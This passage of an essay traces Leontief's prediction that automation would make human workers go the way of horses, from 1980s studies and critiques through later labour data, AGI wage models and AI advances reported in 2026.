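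Mabry and Sharplin say Leontief asserted that the invisible hand of the market "is becoming obsolete", but they give no source. They warn that people who believed this might abandon capitalism. The word "obsolete" does not appear in the keynote as Fabius Maximus reprints it. Leontief doubted there only that surplus workers would fare any better in the market than surplus horses had, and he still wanted the market to set wages.

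Leontief came closest to their claim in the abstract of an article he published that September, *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income* (Leontief 1983). He argued that the price mechanism had worked well because nineteenth-century technology made labour more important, and that computers and robots were now making it less important. His claim that markets would stop distributing income acceptably was narrower than a claim that they were obsolete. His remedies for rich countries ranged from unemployment relief to income policies like Sweden's. For poorer countries, whose workers he had left out of the keynote, he recommended public works and keeping on more workers than employers needed, because governments there could seldom manage direct transfers efficiently.

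### What Congress's technology office expected

In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, reached a conclusion between Leontief's and Cato's. The report covered factory equipment such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. The office expected this equipment to reduce manufacturing jobs, but not necessarily to cause "significant national unemployment during this decade or even the next".

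The office gave several reasons. The labour force was growing more slowly, so the economy needed fewer new jobs. Factories would need workers to make capital goods, including the new equipment. Companies would install the machines gradually and use them imperfectly. They also tended to automate when business was good, which let them shrink their workforces by not replacing people who left. One West German study estimated that the newest flexible manufacturing systems would displace 1,000 to 3,000 people by 1990, less than 1% of the country's metalworkers. The office thought changes in what customers bought, and from which countries, affected employment much more than technology did.

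It was less optimistic about individual workers. Machine operators, labourers and factory clerks were the most likely to lose their jobs. Makers of automation equipment would create fewer jobs than its users eliminated, and would hire mainly salaried staff, so few displaced production workers could find jobs with them. This weakens Bartlett's argument, taken from the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, that building machines creates work for some people even as the machines put others out of work. Towns that depended on declining industries could suffer even if national unemployment stayed low. Mabry and Sharplin had more faith in retraining, noting that young people were already learning to use computers and that employers were paying more attention to retraining older staff.

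The office's forecast is compatible with much of Leontief's. It covered mainly factories up to the end of the century, while he set no date and expected computers to displace people faster in services. The office also warned that the available data could indicate only the likely direction of change. Its national outlook drew partly on a new input-output study by Leontief and Faye Duchin. Bartlett had seen the study in draft and thought it ran counter to Leontief's earlier warnings.

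## How the prediction has fared, 1986 to 2026

Leontief did not use his input-output tables in the keynote, but he soon applied them to automation in a study with Faye Duchin, a colleague at New York University. *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (Leontief and Duchin, 1986) concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy moved smoothly from the old technology to the new. This conclusion was much milder than Leontief's remark to *Time* that workers would go the way of the horse, but it did not contradict the keynote, which gave no date for its prediction.

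### What Leontief and Duchin calculated

The economists Hunt and Hunt (1986) explain in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* that Leontief and Duchin based their study on official input-output tables and census counts of jobs by occupation. They then changed the coefficients to represent robots, computers, computer-controlled machine tools, and electronic equipment for offices and schools. They took future demand mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast.

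They ran the model first with technology frozen at its 1980 level, and then with firms adopting computers slowly or quickly. In all these runs, the economy needed more workers than the country was likely to have. So in a final run they kept the quick adoption and scaled down demand until the number of jobs matched the expected number of workers.

Leontief and Duchin found that computers would reduce employment in 2000 to 8–12% below what the same output would need with unchanged technology. That percentage measures labor saved, not unemployment. If unchanged technology would need 170 million workers but only 145 million people want jobs, a 12% saving still leaves nearly 150 million jobs. The final run could not have produced mass unemployment, because Leontief and Duchin had adjusted demand to give everyone work. Their mild conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the bureau's demand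 forecast as on their findings about machines.

The final run did show which jobs would grow and shrink. Hunt and Hunt give these figures for 1982 to 1995:

| Occupation | Jobs in 1982 (thousands) | Projected for 1995 (thousands) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 107,284 | 143,753 | +34% |
| Professionals | 16,292 | 25,858 | +59% |
| Managers | 11,218 | 12,484 | +11% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3,270 | 4,761 | +46% |
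| All clerical workers | 18,032 | 17,786 | −1% |
| Secretaries | 4,951 | 4,592 | −7% |
| Office machine operators | 811 | 224 | −72% |
| Bank tellers | 494 | 404 | −18% |
| Telephone operators | 355 | 356 | 0% |
| Cashiers | 1,568 | 2,186 | +39% |

Clerical jobs would fall from 16.8% of all jobs to 12.4%. The number of telephone operators would stay the same, although Leontief had used them for years as his example of a vanishing occupation.

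Leontief and Duchin projected a rise in farm jobs only because they assumed no technical progress except in computers, so feeding more people would take more farm workers. Hunt and Hunt remark that nobody really expected farm jobs to rise.

Hunt and Hunt also objected to how Leontief and Duchin treated typing. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would save 80% of a typist's time and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990, which would cut typing labour by 56%. The 80% came from the most optimistic source they cited. Another source reported a saving of 20%, which would cut typing labour by only 14%. Leontief and Duchin also assumed that well-managed offices would not use the machines to produce extra drafts. Hunt and Hunt called this "untenable", because offices bought word processors partly to redraft more. An office with one secretary would also probably keep that secretary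 however fast the typing became.

In 1987 a panel of the national academies, including the engineering academy that had hosted Leontief's keynote, reviewed Leontief and Duchin's study in *Technology and Employment*. It criticised the study for relying on thin evidence from case studies and for assuming that computers would spread rapidly. A more basic objection was that the study ignored the extra sales that result when computers make a service cheaper. The panel considered it even more serious that the study modelled the whole economy but let only one technology advance. These two errors have opposite effects on the estimate of job losses, since ignoring extra sales exaggerates the losses while freezing other technologies exaggerates the need for workers.

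The panel also described a study of Leontief's favourite example, in which Denny and Fuss examined four occupations at Bell Canada between 1952 and 1972, as customers began to dial their own long-distance calls. The company needed less labour for each unit of output, especially from the least skilled workers, but output grew so much that employment in the four occupations rose. In the keynote Leontief had held the number of calls constant, which would have led him to predict, wrongly, that employment in these occupations would fall over those twenty years.

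According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment grew by about 25% between 1982 and 1995, not 34%, and reached nearly 137 million in 2000. Unemployment averaged 4% that year and factory workers still worked about 41 hours a week, so the country reached low unemployment without the shorter week Leontief thought it would need. Clerical jobs rose from about 16.4 million in 1983 to 18.7 million in 2000, but their share of employment fell from about 16% to 14%. Leontief and Duchin had predicted this relative decline but expected it to be faster. Farming moved in the opposite direction from their projection, and in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) puts farming's share of the workforce in 2000 at 2%.

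### New tasks for people, and for horses

Unemployment has stayed well below its 1982 peak for most of the time since, apart from the pandemic spring of 2020. Many writers have therefore called the horse comparison a failed prediction, including the World Economic Forum in a 2024 article that *Learning (more) from horse employment history* cites. According to that essay, Leontief warned of "a similar fate for humans" after describing horses as obsolete. The sentence on page 3 of his paper predicts only a smaller role for people, though he made the stronger prediction himself to *Time*.

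Labour's share of income tests the weaker claim better than unemployment does. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series for American business outside farming, that share fell after 2000. By the third quarter of 2025 it was below 54%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Leontief had expected a fall, but economists disagree about how much of the fall comes from technology and how much from trade, the market power of large firms and the way statisticians measure income.

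Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo replied directly to the comparison in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, firms automate old tasks and also invent new, more complex ones. They argued that people differ from horses because people have a comparative advantage in the new tasks. Labour can keep its share of income if new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

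There is good evidence that new tasks have mattered. In *New Frontiers* (2021), Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller compared eight decades of new job titles with census records and estimated that most American workers are now in kinds of job added since 1940. Until about 1980, the new work was mostly in factories and offices and paid mid-level wages. Since then, it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

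But horses also got new tasks for most of the nineteenth century. The railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. Horses were then needed to take passengers and freight to and from the stations, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses kept this work only until engines could do it too, so Acemoglu and Restrepo's reply depends on machines remaining worse than people at the new tasks firms invent.

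Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that the standard argument about where the saved money goes, which Bartlett made in 1984, would have applied just as well to horses, which needed only enough work to pay for their oats and grooming.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show that comparative advantage did not save horses. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer has 3 acres to plough each day and rents out any spare capacity for haulage. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it takes three-fifths of the day and has time left to haul 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time to haul 30. The horse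 adds 10 ton-miles this way, twice the 5 it would add by hauling.

Suppose haulage pays 20 cents a ton-mile, and at that rate a horse earns the farmer $2 a day. If the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer will get rid of it. Comparative advantage determines the horse's best job but does not guarantee that the job will pay for its keep. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but if feed makes up half of the $3, halving its price still leaves a cost of $2.25, which is more than the horse earns. The stable, the vet and the farmer's time did not become cheaper as hay did.

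The same arithmetic applies to people. A person whose best work is worth less than the cost of living can always find something useful to do, but cannot live on the pay. Comparative advantage is a good answer to the claim that there will be no work left, but it does not address Leontief's point that wages can fall only so far.

### Wages when machines can do all the work

Since 2024 several economists have modelled an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives the output of such an economy as Y = A F(K, L + M), where A is technology, K is capital, L is workers and M is machines. Because L and M are added together, another machine raises output in the same way as another worker.

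In a simple version of the model, output is the square root of K × (L + M), where K is capital, L is the number of workers and M is the number of machines. Workers and machines together earn half of output. With 100 units of capital, 100 workers and no machines, output is 100 and each worker earns 0.5. Adding 300 machines doubles output to 200 but halves the wage to 0.25, because 400 workers and machines now share the same capital. If capital also quadruples, output reaches 400 and the wage returns to 0.5. In both cases, workers' share of output falls from 50% to 12.5%. Wages therefore depend on whether other capital keeps pace with the machines. The paper proposes giving workers a small part of the growing output, which is close to Leontief's income policy.

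In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model machines that take on increasingly complex tasks. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and machines reach it, wages collapse. The model puts Leontief's disagreement with Acemoglu and Restrepo in a form that evidence could settle, although nobody yet knows where the limit is.

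In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo studies the case in which machines can do the new tasks too. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which would hold back growth if its supply stopped rising, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which would not. He assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He concludes that computers will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

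In this economy, a worker's labor is worth the computing power it saves. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes 100 units of computing, and each unit would add 20 cents to output if used elsewhere. An hour of a bookkeeper's time is then worth $20, and 100 bookkeepers do the work of 10,000 units. If computers supply another 10,000 units, workers receive half of all income. If computers supply 990,000, each worker still earns $20 an hour, but workers as a group receive only 1% of income. This is very close to what Leontief wrote on page 3, since people keep their jobs and wages but stop being important to production.

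Restrepo also explains why people and computers would not divide the bottleneck work between them. Because the supply of computing grows every year while the number of people does not, an essential task done only by people would hold back everything else. Its price would rise until using computers for it became profitable.

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AGI. Any group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so the market must pay workers as a whole at least that much. The argument works only if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land, and would have to compete for it with everyone outside. Horses were in this position, because a farm that kept them had to pay for fields that a neighbour with a tractor could use more profitably. Restrepo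 replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. This is much less reassuring for tenants than for workers who own land, like the Iowa family in Leontief's 1982 essay.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose in the move to full automation. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to pay workers less than they are worth. They expect the change to be slow, citing an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for decades at many tasks the technology can already do, even if its cost halved every year.

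Restrepo's own figures suggest that his end state is distant. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ or more. Eight billion brains would therefore perform at least 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second, about 80,000 times as many as the world's computers. The comparison is rough because software may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

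In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo's paper argues most human work won't be automated, because it isn't important enough. Restrepo described only a "possibility" that much of today's work "may never be automated". Even if people keep doing that work, in his model their wages for it stay below the cost of having computers do it.

Others have changed his assumptions to keep people essential. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing if there is at least one essential physical task that machines can never do. That would reverse Leontief's history, in which machines took over physical work and people remained valuable for their thinking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still be needed because somebody has to check what machines produce and take responsibility for it. This is plausible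 for a medical diagnosis or a bridge, but people will keep the job of checking only where machines cannot do it equally well.

### Instructions and imagination in 2026

Leontief thought machines could in principle replace anyone who worked by following specific instructions. In 2015 most labour economists would have accepted that this described what computers did. Autor wrote that year that computers replaced workers in "routine, codifiable tasks" and made workers' problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable. He called the obstacles to automating judgment and common sense "immense".

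Those obstacles have since shrunk a great deal. Programmers once had to write down the rules for a task before a computer could do it, but current AI systems learn from examples, so nobody has to know the rules. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, tests whether a system can work out a rule it hasn't seen before. In October 2025 Thompson and colleagues gave the best AI score as 16%, against a human average of 62%, and used the gap to argue that AGI might be a long way off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Solving puzzles is not the same as doing a job, but Leontief's condition now looks too narrow, since machines can do a good deal of work that nobody could reduce to instructions.

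The effect on employment is less clear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used American payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work itself rather than helping someone do it. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark up to 2024 and found no measurable change in pay or hours. Both findings can be right, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they cut the pay or hours of existing staff. Both studies also predate the systems of 2026.

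Leontief's one exception to his prediction was creative imagination. In November 2026 Understanding AI reported, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, his company's AI. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859, with no set of instructions to follow.

Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it in a remark Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The proof therefore doesn't show that a machine could have done it alone, but a machine did supply much of the invention in solving one of the hardest problems in mathematics. That is difficult to reconcile with the idea that imagination is irreplaceable.

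Computers also did much of the checking. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean's community certified it the next day and announced the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Few other kinds of creative work can be checked this way. Leontief thought that leadership and entrepreneurship also required imagination, but no program can verify a business plan line by line.
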